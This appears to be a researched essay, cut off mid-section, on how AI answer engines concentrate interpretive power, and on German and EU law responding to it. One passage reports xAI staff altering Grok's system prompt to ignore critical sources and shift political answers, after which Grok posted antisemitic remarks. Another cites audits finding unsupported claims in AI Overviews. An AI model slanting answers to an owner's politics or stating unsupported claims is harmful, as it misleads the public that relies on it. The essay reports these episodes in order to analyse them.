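# Concentration of interpretive power when AI answers replace search result pages

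## How AI answers replaced the list of search results

An answer engine is a service that retrieves web pages and replies to a question with a written answer. Some are built into a search engine, such as Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries placed above the list of links. Others are chatbots that can search the web, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. For more than two decades before answer engines, a web search produced a results page, a ranked list of links from which the reader chose what to open. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, according to *Answer Engines Redefine Search* in Communications of the ACM.

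A few companies produce most AI answers, on subjects from train times to abortion law. Publishers, regulators, legal scholars and the companies themselves disagree about whether this narrows what the public reads and believes, and about what the law should do if it does.

### One question, two systems

Take a question on which informed people disagree: should a city adopt rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge?

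A reader who types this into a traditional search engine gets about ten links. They might include an encyclopedia article, a newspaper explainer, an economist's study of one city, a tenants' union, a landlords' association and the city's own housing department. Each link shows a headline, a web address and a line or two of text. The reader recognizes some names, distrusts others, opens two or three pages and goes back for another if they disagree. The search company has real influence because it ranks the links and most people never look past the first page, but the reader still has to choose among them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe this older division of labor as one in which Google chose what to surface and users chose what to read and whom to trust.

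An answer engine handles the same question in five steps.

1. It rewrites the query. Software turns the reader's question into search terms, often several sets of them. AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, splits one question into several searches and returns a single answer, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. For rent control the searches might cover housing supply, evictions and the experience of other cities. Three searches on housing supply and none on evictions would tilt the answer before any page had come back.
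2. It retrieves pages. The searches run against an index of the web and return candidates. For AI Overviews, a custom version of Gemini, Google's language model, works alongside the company's ordinary ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.
3. It selects passages. The model writes from a limited stretch of text that the software loads for it, so parts of some pages go in and the rest stays out.
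4. It writes one text. The language model composes a few paragraphs from the passages, with its training also shaping what it writes.
5. It attaches citations, usually a handful of links beside or beneath the sentences they are supposed to support.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model works from documents that a reader can check, so its answers should contain fewer made-up claims than those of a chatbot that relies on training alone. The reader who asked about rent control now has a short, fluent summary and perhaps five links, and can stop reading there.

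### The three decisions

Interpretive power consists of three decisions that the company now makes instead of the reader: which sources to base the answer on, what to take from them, and how to word it.

An AI Overview is only partly a digest of the links below it. Google has described the summaries as based on "top web results", but when Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from a US location in March and April 2026, 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. A reader who scrolls down to check an answer will therefore find a somewhat different set of sources, chosen by a process that Google does not document.

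The second decision, what to use from the retrieved pages, is harder to see from outside. Suppose one of the pages is a study with two findings: rent control kept sitting tenants in their homes, and landlords responded by taking apartments off the rental market. An answer can report only one of these findings and still be true and accurately cited. Someone who opened the study would probably come across the other finding, but nothing in the answer shows that it was left out.

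Wording also affects the impression an AI answer leaves. "Rent control protects existing tenants, though many economists warn that it reduces supply" and "Many economists warn that rent control reduces supply, though it protects existing tenants" contain the same facts but leave different impressions. Sometimes the wording also departs from the sources. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews down into 98,020 separate claims, compared each with the pages cited for it, and found that 11.0% lacked support. About 4% conflicted with the cited page. For the other 7% or so, the researchers could not find the point in the text they managed to retrieve, so the total may be slightly overstated. Even if every claim is supported, an answer to a contested question can be slanted by selection and emphasis, which a check of single claims cannot detect.

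Google and OpenAI can shape how their answers present rent control even if nobody at either company has a view on it. They exercise interpretive power across many topics at once, through the design of the retrieval system, the training of the model and the instructions they give it, and there may be nobody at the company who intended or has examined the effect on any one topic. Newspaper editors, by contrast, exercise this power story by story, and a reader can often name the editor.

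The company also decides whether to write an answer. In Xu and colleagues' sample, AI Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries, and they appeared markedly less often on politically sensitive topics. "Should cities adopt rent control?" is therefore much more likely to produce a summary than "rent control", though the topic's political sensitivity makes a summary less likely in either case. Google says it holds the feature back on sensitive or fast-moving topics, but it does not publish the criteria.

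### How many people get their answers this way

According to Google's own count, reported by Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. AI Overviews expanded from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026).

France was the notable exception in Europe until July 22, 2026, when Google launched both AI Overviews and AI Mode there. Nine other European countries had received AI Overviews in March 2025. PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026) links the delay to France's strict enforcement of neighboring rights, which entitle press publishers to payment when platforms reuse their work, though Google never gave a reason. The trade associations CPA, GESTE and SPIIL complained in a joint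 statement on launch day, *Déploiement d’AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026), that French publishers had learned of the launch when the public did.

Estimates of how often AI Overviews appear vary with the queries each researcher used. The rate was 13.7% across all the trending queries in Xu and colleagues' sample, but 67% for the United States in 2025 in Aral and colleagues' fixed set of queries. The search analytics firm SISTRIX, whose figures PPC Land reports, found AI Overviews on roughly 20% of German keywords. Trending searches are mostly short strings of keywords, whereas the fixed set drew partly on collections of full questions. For questions alone, the two academic studies are much closer, at 64.7% in Xu and colleagues' sample and 60% worldwide in Aral and colleagues' set. The rate for questions is probably the most relevant to public debate, because people who want to understand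 a dispute tend to ask about it in a sentence. Google's users are also asking longer questions, according to Pichai, who said that AI Mode queries are about three times the length of traditional searches, as reported by Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

Market shares are murkier. Google holds about 90% of the ordinary search market and Microsoft's Bing about 4%, according to Negreiro, in *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament. If answer engines are a market of their own, Google's lead depends heavily on what one counts:

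- Counting traffic, Aral and colleagues cite an estimate for August 2025 that gave Google 92% of all AI search and left 8% for ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and the other chatbots together.
- Counting searches, OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's volume had reached a fifth of Google's. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, objects that the comparison lacks a baseline.
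- Counting people, ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, by the figure in The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*, and Google's separate Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.
- Counting AI agents, a broader category that includes software for carrying out tasks, the French competition authority concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the world market.

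User totals in particular are a poor measure of how much people rely on a service. AI Mode had a billion monthly users by May, but *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that it accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October in a dataset from the analytics firm Similarweb. Still, two or three companies account for most of the activity by every one of these counts.

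The figure for Europe is more precise because EU law requires large services to publish it. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. The company's previous figure was 159.1 million, as Search Engine Journal reported in August when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine.

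Surveys give a better idea of what people do with these services. The newest is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which its co-author Simon (2026) summarizes in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. Across nine countries, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the past week. In the six countries surveyed since 2024, 51% now use a standalone AI system every week. The share who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The share using it for news is much smaller, at 9%, up from 3% in 2024.

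The institute's larger annual survey produced nearly the same result. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news each week and 1% named them as their main source. Growth was uneven, with none in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

The news figures cover people who deliberately turn to a chatbot for news, so they may understate the size of the whole issue. A person wondering about rent control would more likely describe that as looking something up. Google also switches AI Overviews off for some queries about breaking stories but leaves them on for background questions about the same events, so the summary tends to appear when a reader wants an explanation. In Simon's survey, 64% of respondents chose speed and ease as the main reason for using AI, and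 only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

### Pluralism and homogenization

Media lawyers have long distinguished between external and internal pluralism. External pluralism is diversity that comes from having many independent outlets. A city with a conservative daily, a left-wing daily and a tenants' newsletter has some, even if each prints only one side on rent control. Internal pluralism is diversity of views within a single outlet or service, which is what many countries ask of their public broadcasters. The web has plenty of external pluralism, but how much of it reaches someone who reads only the AI answer depends on that answer's internal pluralism.

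Exposure diversity is the diversity of what people actually see, as distinct from what is available to them. The tenants' union and the landlords' association can both keep their pages online and in Google's index, but if most people who ask about rent control read the same few paragraphs and neither page, exposure diversity falls. It could also rise, because many people opened only the first link on a results page, and an answer that fairly sets out arguments from five sources shows them more than they saw before. AI answers should be compared with what readers used to do, rather than with an imaginary reader who worked through all ten links.

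In this debate, homogenization means growing similarity in sources, answers or beliefs. Sources become more alike when more of the citations go to the same few websites. Answers can become more alike between rival services or between one service's replies to different people. Beliefs become more alike when the public ends up knowing and thinking the same things.

Evidence that AI services share sources does not prove that their answers are alike or that their readers' beliefs are converging. Two services might both rely on Wikipedia and one newspaper, yet write quite different answers on rent control because they select different passages. Or they might cite forty websites between them and write the same answer, because all forty repeat one study. Even if every service gave an identical reply, landlords and tenants would still disagree, because they have different interests and experience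 and talk to different people. Beliefs can also converge for good reasons, as when more residents learn that their city's cap exempts new buildings.

The three levels also need different evidence. Counting citations can show whether sources are concentrating, and comparing texts can show whether answers are. Only studies of people can establish what happens to beliefs, and there are fewer of these because they are slower and more expensive. An audit of search output, such as Aral and colleagues', can cover sources and answers but not readers' beliefs. At every level, showing that concentration is growing requires a comparison over time or with the results page, since two answers may be alike today only because the pages behind them always were.

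People have taken four positions on these questions. Some argue that media pluralism law should govern answer engines because they influence how the public forms opinions much as broadcasters do. Others see a problem of market power, in which Google and a few rivals stand between publishers and readers and can dictate terms to both. Defenders of the technology argue that AI answers do not narrow public understanding and may give many people a wider view than the links they used to click. Opponents of regulation argue that a state with the authority to decide what counts as a diverse answer would endanger public debate more than the companies do.

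## The case for applying media pluralism law to answer engines

Supporters of applying media pluralism law to answer engines start from a rule in German broadcasting law. For decades, it has barred any company from gaining dominant power over public opinion, even if the company has never misused its power. Opinion power, or *Meinungsmacht*, is the ability to influence how the public forms its opinions. Supporters therefore care less about whether Google's answers on rent control are fair today than about how many people depend on them and what would stop Google from changing them.

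### Preventing dominance before anyone abuses it

The Federal Constitutional Court developed the rule in a series of rulings on broadcasting. In 1961 it struck down Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's attempt to set up a television company under federal control, holding that neither the state nor any single group in society may control broadcasting. In 1981, in a case about private stations in the Saarland, the court ruled that lawmakers could not leave diversity to the market. They had to create safeguards in advance, because a concentration of opinion power is very hard to undo. A 1986 ruling on private broadcasting in Lower Saxony confirmed this and obliged lawmakers to prevent dominant opinion power from arising.

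Supporters give two reasons for acting so early. The first is that a company that dominates public debate also influences the debate about whether to restrain it, and politicians who depend on its coverage have a motive to leave it alone. Silvio Berlusconi, who controlled Italy's three largest private television channels while he was prime minister, is the usual example. The second is that damage to public opinion is hard to prove afterward, since nobody can rerun an election with different news coverage.

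The court based its strict approach to broadcasting on the medium's wide reach, its immediacy and the persuasive force of moving pictures. AI answers have the reach and the immediacy, but a paragraph of text about rent control hardly persuades as television does. It may persuade in another way, because it reads like a neutral summary with no author. In 2018 the court warned that algorithms on the internet tailor content to what users already like and that commercial platforms do not select for diversity. It concluded that Germany still needs public broadcasting as a counterweight and upheld the license fee, but it did not order lawmakers to regulate search engines as they regulate television.

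### From broadcasters to answer engines

Natali Helberger, a media lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, applied the concept of opinion power to online platforms in *The Political Power of Platforms* (2020). She argued that social networks hold this power themselves and do more than pass on what others say. European governments were then pressing the networks to remove misinformation, and she thought this made the problem worse by giving the platforms even more decisions about what the public should see. She wanted lawmakers to disperse the power instead.

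*Dealing with Opinion Power in the Platform World* (Seipp, Helberger and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument by distinguishing a platform's influence on what individual citizens read, on newsrooms that rely on its tools and audiences, and on the whole media system, in which every outlet depends on the same few companies. An answer engine can have all three effects. The communication researcher Wiebke Loosen described the effect on newsrooms at a symposium in Hamburg in June 2026, saying that journalists must now make their work readable for machines while resisting the idea that machines can replace them (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *Where Search and AI Converge*, 2026).

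The most influential application of media pluralism law to AI answers is Lewandowski's (2025) *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt*, a report for Germany's 14 state media authorities, which license and supervise private broadcasters and oversee online media. Lewandowski examined Google, Bing, Perplexity and ChatGPT in May 2025. He concluded that finding information and using it, once separate steps, are merging, and that the text the user reads is a new document that exists nowhere else on the web.

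Lewandowski's account of the effect on diversity is more mixed than the political debate suggests. He accepts that an AI answer can show people more positions than they would have found themselves, because it gathers several perspectives in an accessible form. He is more worried about the long run. In the studies he reviewed, websites lost between 18% and more than 50% of their traffic, and publishers who depend on advertising and subscriptions may no longer be able to afford good work. Political parties, PR agencies, lobby groups, charities and companies can go on supplying free material because they do not need to earn money from their pages. On rent control, for example, the landlords' association and the tenants' union would both still be online in ten years, but the newspaper that checked their claims against each other might be gone, and an answer engine could then cite five sources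 that all have a stake in the outcome.

Nobody has yet shown that clicks lost to AI answers are closing newsrooms, and Lewandowski calls his findings a snapshot of a field that changes quickly. Under the constitutional court's doctrine, though, lawmakers do not have to wait for newsrooms to close before they act.

The authorities then asked two law professors what existing law could do. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, Oster and Busch (2026) accept Lewandowski's diagnosis and describe a downward spiral in which good journalism improves AI answers and so speeds up its own displacement. The authorities commissioned both reports and would gain powers from the reforms under discussion. This interest is not a reason to dismiss the reports, and Oster and Busch find that current law gives the authorities less power than they might have hoped.

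### Why ownership limits miss a company that owns no outlet

The traditional way to limit opinion power is to limit how much of the media one company can own. Germany does this through the State Media Treaty, under which its 16 federal states jointly regulate broadcasting and online media. Section 60 presumes dominant opinion power when a company's television channels reach an average audience share of 30% over a year, or 25% if the company also dominates a related media market. A company above the threshold may not acquire more channels.

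The test starts from a company's share of the television audience, which makes it hard to apply to other media. In 2006 the commission that applies it stopped Axel Springer, publisher of Germany's largest newspaper, the tabloid *Bild*, from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. The companies' combined influence exceeded the threshold only because the commission converted newspaper readership into an equivalent share of the television audience, and the courts later held the decision unlawful. The law has no way to count a search engine's audience. Google owns no German television channel, so its audience share under section 60 is zero, however many people read its answers.

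The European Media Freedom Act, a newer EU regulation, covers more than television. Nearly all of it has applied since August 2025, according to Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). Article 22 requires each member state to assess how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence, separately from the usual competition review. The assessment must consider how the merger would affect the formation of public opinion, including online, and whether the outlets could survive without the merger.

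The merger test would matter if OpenAI tried to buy a newspaper group. It does not cover a company that becomes powerful by building a popular product, as Google did with AI Overviews. A licensing agreement between an AI company and a publisher also falls outside the test unless it gives one control over the other. In *Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt*, an earlier opinion from April 2026, Busch and Oster recommend extending the Act to search engines and note that the German states still had to write the merger test into their own law. A bill before the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, would give the media authorities powers to enforce duties under the Act.

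### Owners who changed the answers

Ownership limits respond to the fear that an owner will use an outlet to push a political line. The best-documented cases of this among AI services come from xAI, founded by Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on his social network X and can search the web.

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the text a company gives its model before every conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval. In May Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company again blamed an unauthorized change, and afterwards began publishing its prompts.

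These two episodes show how easily someone inside a company can change political answers for every user at once, but they don't show that Musk ordered the changes. The evidence of his involvement is stronger for the following summer. In June, after Grok answered a user that right-wing political violence had been the more frequent and deadly kind in recent years, Musk publicly called the answer false and said he was working on it. In early July the company instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and xAI withdrew part of the instructions. That same week Musk objected when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. He promised a fix, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead.

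The New York Times reconstructed these changes in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) and asked successive versions of the chatbot a standard set of political questions. By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on others.

A newspaper owner who wants a new political line has to get it past editors and reporters, who can argue, leak or resign. Musk changed Grok's with a few sentences of instructions in about a day. But his control was crude, as the Hitler episode and the leftward shifts show, and the public learned of the changes almost immediately, partly because Musk announced them and partly because the results were grotesque. Outsiders would have much more trouble noticing if a larger company made its answers on rent control slightly more favorable to landlords. Google's best-known political intervention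 in its chatbot came in 2024, when it stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections. The Grok case is therefore evidence that owners can bend answers to their politics, but only weak evidence that the owners of the most widely used engines do so.

### Transparency and non-discrimination in the State Media Treaty

Germany's states foresaw part of the problem. Their State Media Treaty has covered search engines as "media intermediaries" since November 7, 2020 (Ukrow, 2021, *ZAK objects to cooperation between Google and German Health Ministry*). A media intermediary collects, selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into a complete product of its own. Services with fewer than a million monthly users in Germany are exempt from the main duties.

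Section 93, the transparency rule, requires intermediaries to publish the main criteria they use to select and present content, the relative weight of those criteria, and an explanation of how their algorithms work. Users must be able to find this information easily.

Section 94 forbids an intermediary from discriminating against journalistic services whose visibility it strongly influences. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published criteria, without good reason, to help or harm a particular service, or if the criteria themselves systematically hinder particular services. A search engine would break the rule by deliberately ranking conservative newspapers lower because of their politics, but not by listing one conservative paper's article on rent control in eighth place. The affected publisher can complain to its media authority, and in obvious cases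 the authority can act without a complaint.

Neither section requires the results to contain a range of views, which media law calls internal pluralism. Both instead secure external pluralism by protecting publishers from unfair treatment, on the assumption that readers will find diversity for themselves if many independent outlets remain visible. This approach suits a list of links better than a single answer.

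The authorities have used both rules against Google. In June 2021 their joint Commission for Licensing and Supervision (ZAK) objected to how Google Search prioritized a federal health portal, according to ZAK's *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit* (2021). On the same day it dismissed four complaints from regional publishers about Google News Showcase, a service that displays articles from selected publishers. In 2023 the authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein demanded that Google tell YouTube's users why it showed them particular videos, according to Etteldorf's *German media regulator urges YouTube to comply with transparency obligations* (2023). The health portal case is the nearest precedent for AI Overviews, because there too Google gave one chosen source of information priority over the rest. The difference is that the favored text in 2021 came from a ministry, while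 Google writes the text of AI Overviews itself.

### Why the answer fits these rules badly

The central legal question is whether Google wrote the text. Oster and Busch argue that an AI answer is normally the provider's own content. This is clearest when the model makes something up, because no outside author exists. They think it also holds when the model only condenses a real source. If an answer engine reduces a scholar's essay to bullet points, the scholar did not write those points and may well disagree with them. The exception is a passage that readers can clearly recognize as somebody else's, such as a marked quotation.

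German courts had already been moving this way. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google's autocomplete suggestions are Google's own content because Google's program puts the words together. On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court applied similar reasoning to AI Overviews, regarding the overview as Google's own statement. It prohibited Google from linking a company to scams or dubious business practices, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

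Treating a company as the author of its answers does little for pluralism, because authors are liable only for unlawful statements, such as defamation, and hardly any of what worries pluralism lawyers is unlawful. Oster and Busch give the example of an answer engine that invents false information shortly before a federal election. Germany has no general law against false statements, so in most cases the provider would face no consequences. Sections 93 and 94 apply to companies that present other people's content, and on a strict reading they do not cover the answer at all. Google therefore has fewer duties of care for a text it composed than for a list of links to other people's texts. Oster and Busch think it should have more duties for the text it composed.

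Germany's rules for online journalism do not close the gap either. They require journalists to follow recognized professional standards, including checking accuracy. But in Oster and Busch's view, the law treats content as journalism only if a human exercises editorial control over it, and nobody at Google reads an AI Overview before it appears.

Links inside an answer are harder to classify. Oster and Busch treat a link offered as further reading much like an ordinary search result, so the non-discrimination rule applies to how the provider chooses it. They treat a link that supports a particular sentence as part of the answer, like a footnote in an essay, which the provider may choose as freely as any author would. They expect most links to be further reading, but AI Overviews commonly attach links to particular passages, so many could fall outside the rule.

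Suppose an answer engine consistently reports the finding that rent control shrinks the supply of apartments but omits the finding that it keeps tenants in their homes. Every sentence is true and defames nobody. The engine links to the study, so the study's publisher has no complaint about visibility, and no journalistic standard applies. On Oster and Busch's reading, no provision of the State Media Treaty covers this answer, although the constitutional court's doctrine is meant to guard against this kind of influence.

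Oster and Busch suggest that duties modeled on sections 93 and 94 would help, because transparency might expose invented claims and non-discrimination might prevent some of them. This is the least convincing part of their analysis. A list of ranking criteria does not show that a particular sentence is false, and a company can treat every publisher equally while its model still makes things up. Their warning against stretching the present rules to cover AI answers is more convincing. Under the German constitution, an authority needs a clear statutory basis before it imposes a burden, and the companies have their own freedom of communication, which opponents of state diversity rules also invoke. No supreme court has yet decided how far regulation of AI answers may go. Oster and Busch therefore want lawmakers to create a separate legal category for AI search engines, with its own duties.

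Wolfgang Schulz, who directs the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, reached a similar conclusion at the Hamburg symposium. He argued that generative AI is undermining the distinction between a company's own content and other people's, and that the technology changes within months while legislation takes far longer.

### The proceedings against Google and Perplexity

The media authorities opened formal proceedings against Google and Perplexity in mid-January 2026 without waiting for a new law, according to heise online's *AI Overviews*, which drew on research by the weekly *Die Zeit*. *AI Overviews* says the authorities of Berlin-Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia took the lead, whereas Schäfer's *Rechtsgutachten*, written after the decisions in July, names those of Berlin-Brandenburg and Hamburg/Schleswig-Holstein.

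ZAK announced its first decisions on July 14, 2026. According to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*, ZAK found that both companies are content providers under German media law and that EU law's liability protection for platforms does not cover text the companies generate themselves. It found that the services can also be media intermediaries, because they choose which sources and links appear with the answer.

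ZAK needs both classifications for its case against Google. If the overview is Google's own content and the links below it are other people's, then Google is using its position as an intermediary to promote itself at their expense. ZAK considers this prohibited discrimination and also accuses Google of breaking the transparency rules. The accusations against Perplexity are milder. The company had not appointed a representative in Germany or published the required information, as The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* explains.

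With this construction, ZAK does not have to apply section 94 to the text of the answer, so it avoids the gap that Oster and Busch identified. But section 94 concerns harm to particular journalistic services, and an AI Overview pushes down every link beneath it, journalistic or not. Google can argue that this equal treatment is not discrimination. The Decoder points out that people rarely click on a source once they have their answer, so moving the links higher as a remedy would probably not bring many readers back. Even a complete victory for ZAK would affect only where the overview appears and what Google discloses about it, and Google would still decide how the overview describes rent control.

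The decisions took effect immediately, and the companies had a month to challenge them in court. Google said it would appeal. A spokesperson told Reuters that the decision "fails to recognise how people's preferences when searching for information" are changing, and that the summaries help users discover new content. Perplexity declined to comment on the decision itself.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

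The EU's Digital Services Act takes a different approach, requiring the largest online services to examine the risks they create while setting few rules about what they must show. It defines a very large online platform or search engine as one that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and has been designated by the European Commission. Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks, explicitly including harm to media pluralism. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and Article 40 gives outside researchers a right to data for checking compliance.

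Google Search has been subject to the Digital Services Act's rules for very large online search engines since 2023. The Commission gave ChatGPT the same designation on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, but much of what people ask ChatGPT never leads to a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that ordinary chat could also be covered, because Article 34 extends to "related systems". They expect OpenAI's risk assessment to address how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers.

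A risk assessment could reach further than German law because it can consider an answer engine's whole effect on public debate, including lawful answers that leave things out. But the Act sets no standard for how diverse answers should be, and the company carries out the first assessment itself. OpenAI could examine its own citations, judge the risk small and change nothing, unless the independent auditors or the Commission disagreed.

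The dispute about whose content an answer is also affects whether the Act applies, because the Act regulates intermediaries, which it defines as services handling information that their users provide. Oster and Busch, writing before the designation, reasoned that a company publishing its own text is not an intermediary and that the Commission's approach was therefore open to legal challenge. In the Commission's favour, they noted that the Act defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format" and that lawmakers meant the Act to be neutral between technologies. They also noted that lawmakers adopted it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and would probably have included answer engines had they foreseen them. OpenAI has so far behaved as if the Act applies to it, which makes the objection less pressing in practice.

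The right to data may prove the most useful part of the Act for the debate about pluralism. In autumn 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organization that investigates automated systems, joined other campaign groups and media organizations in a complaint about AI Overviews to the German authority responsible for the Act. When the detailed rules on data access took effect that October, AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests under them. According to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it wants to know how many people still visit a website after a Google search and how many stop at the overview. It also complained that nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had assessed the risks before launching the feature, as the Act requires. Vermeulen and Lemoine described the investigation as under way in September 2026.

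Google disputes studies that attribute falling traffic to its overviews, and it holds the figures that could settle the dispute. The request would therefore fill a gap in the evidence, although it concerns publishers' survival rather than the content of answers. From January, researchers can make similar requests to OpenAI. Researchers without official vetting, including staff of nonprofit groups, will also have a right to data publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface, which might be enough to study which sources ChatGPT cites on contested questions.

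### Germany or Brussels

Google's first defense has been that German media authorities have no jurisdiction. According to heise online, when the proceedings began Google referred the authorities to the European Commission and to Ireland, where its European subsidiary is based. The argument relies on the country-of-origin principle in the EU's E-Commerce Directive, under which an online service follows the law of the member state where it is established and other states may restrict it only in narrowly defined cases. The EU's Court of Justice applied the principle strictly in 2023, when it ruled in a case brought by Google and other platforms that Austria could not impose general duties on services based elsewhere in the EU.

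Busch and Oster reply that the country-of-origin principle does not extend to measures that protect pluralism. The directive states that it does not affect such national measures, and Busch and Oster find further support in recent decisions of the Court of Justice. They also argue that the Digital Services Act does not displace these measures. The Act harmonizes the rules for intermediaries across the EU, but member states may still pursue other legitimate aims, and they have traditionally set their own media policy. Busch and Oster concede, however, that EU law considerably limits how a state may design its rules. They propose amending the German treaties to meet doubts about the principle, which suggests that the question is not settled.

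ZAK's finding that AI answers are the companies' own content could avoid a conflict between German law and the Digital Services Act, because the Act may not govern Google's answers if Google is a content provider. But the E-Commerce Directive covers online publishers as well as intermediaries, so Google could still rely on its Irish base against German law. Oster and Busch also expect a conflict with the Commission, which treats AI search as falling under the Digital Services Act.

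In September 2026 the German states announced plans for a new State Media Treaty that would regulate providers of AI-based information systems, according to taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026). The treaty was still a plan on November 20, when Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, called an update overdue. A new treaty could add the category that German law lacks, but the Court of Justice would ultimately decide whether Germany may apply it to a company based in Ireland.

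## The case for treating the problem as one of market power

Nobody seriously disputes that the European Commission may apply EU competition law to Google. Competition authorities can ask whether publishers were ever free to refuse Google's terms, and they can do so without settling whether Google wrote an AI Overview or only passed it on. People who see AI answers as a problem of market power say publishers were not free, because Google controls so much of the traffic between readers and websites that they must supply their articles on its terms. They expect answers to become less diverse because those terms leave too little money for reporting. If they are right, a fair price or a real power to refuse would do more for diversity than a rule about what an answer must contain.

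### From search traffic to newsroom budgets

The argument has four steps, and the evidence gets thinner along the way.

The case starts with publishers' dependence on Google. Google collects web pages with a program called Googlebot, and it has used the same copy of each page for its list of links and for its AI answers. A newspaper that blocked Googlebot disappeared from both. In September 2023 Google introduced a separate control, Google-Extended, but this kept pages out of the Gemini chatbot, not out of AI Overviews. A publisher could keep a page out of AI Overviews by forbidding Google to quote from it, but this also removed the text under the page's ordinary link, leaving readers less reason to click. The European Publishers Council (2026), a lobby group led by the heads of large media companies, therefore calls Google an unavoidable trading partner. It argues that applying the same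 terms to everybody does not make them fair when nobody can negotiate or refuse them.

AI answers can also substitute for the work they summarize. Suppose a city newspaper spends a month finding out what happened to rents and evictions after the council introduced rent control. An AI Overview can give the main finding in two sentences, and a reader who wanted only the finding then has no reason to open the article. Copyright protects the newspaper's wording but not the facts, so the paraphrase may well be lawful. Google never paid the newspaper to list its work in search results, but it sent readers in return.

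Fewer visits then mean less advertising revenue and fewer chances to sell a subscription. The council adds that publishers who lose contact with their readers also lose user data and brand recognition, which a later payment from Google could not restore.

The best evidence for the last step, from lower revenue to less reporting, comes from the earlier spread of Craigslist, a website for free classified advertisements, across the United States. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (2024), Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin found that the newspapers that had relied most on classified advertising cut more newsroom jobs and covered politics less after Craigslist arrived. For AI answers, this step is still a prediction. The council expects small, regional and specialist publishers to leave the market first. That is plausible, since famous newspapers have more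 readers who come to them directly, but the claim also serves the interests of the council, which represents large publishers and made it in a legal complaint.

### How much traffic publishers have lost

Google sent a third fewer visits to press websites worldwide in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*. Part of that fall is probably due to the US presidential election in November 2024 rather than AI, because people look up far more news than usual in the month of a presidential election.

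Other estimates mostly come from interested parties. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports that publishers' trade associations claim losses of up to 25% and a digital marketing company claims losses of up to 50%. The European Publishers Council says that AI Overviews appear for more than 40% of informational queries, and cites studies that found traffic losses of over 30% for the affected queries. If all of a newspaper's search visitors came through informational queries, spread evenly, these figures would imply a loss of roughly 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of its search traffic. Some publishers report that their click rates have fallen by more than half, which would raise the total to about 20%. So either AI Overviews reduce traffic to news sites more than these averages suggest, or other causes account for a good part of the missing third. Those causes could include changes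 to Google's ranking, the rise of chatbots and readers' move to video.

The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* cites a Reuters Institute survey in which about a fifth of media leaders expected to lose more than 75% of their search traffic over the next few years.

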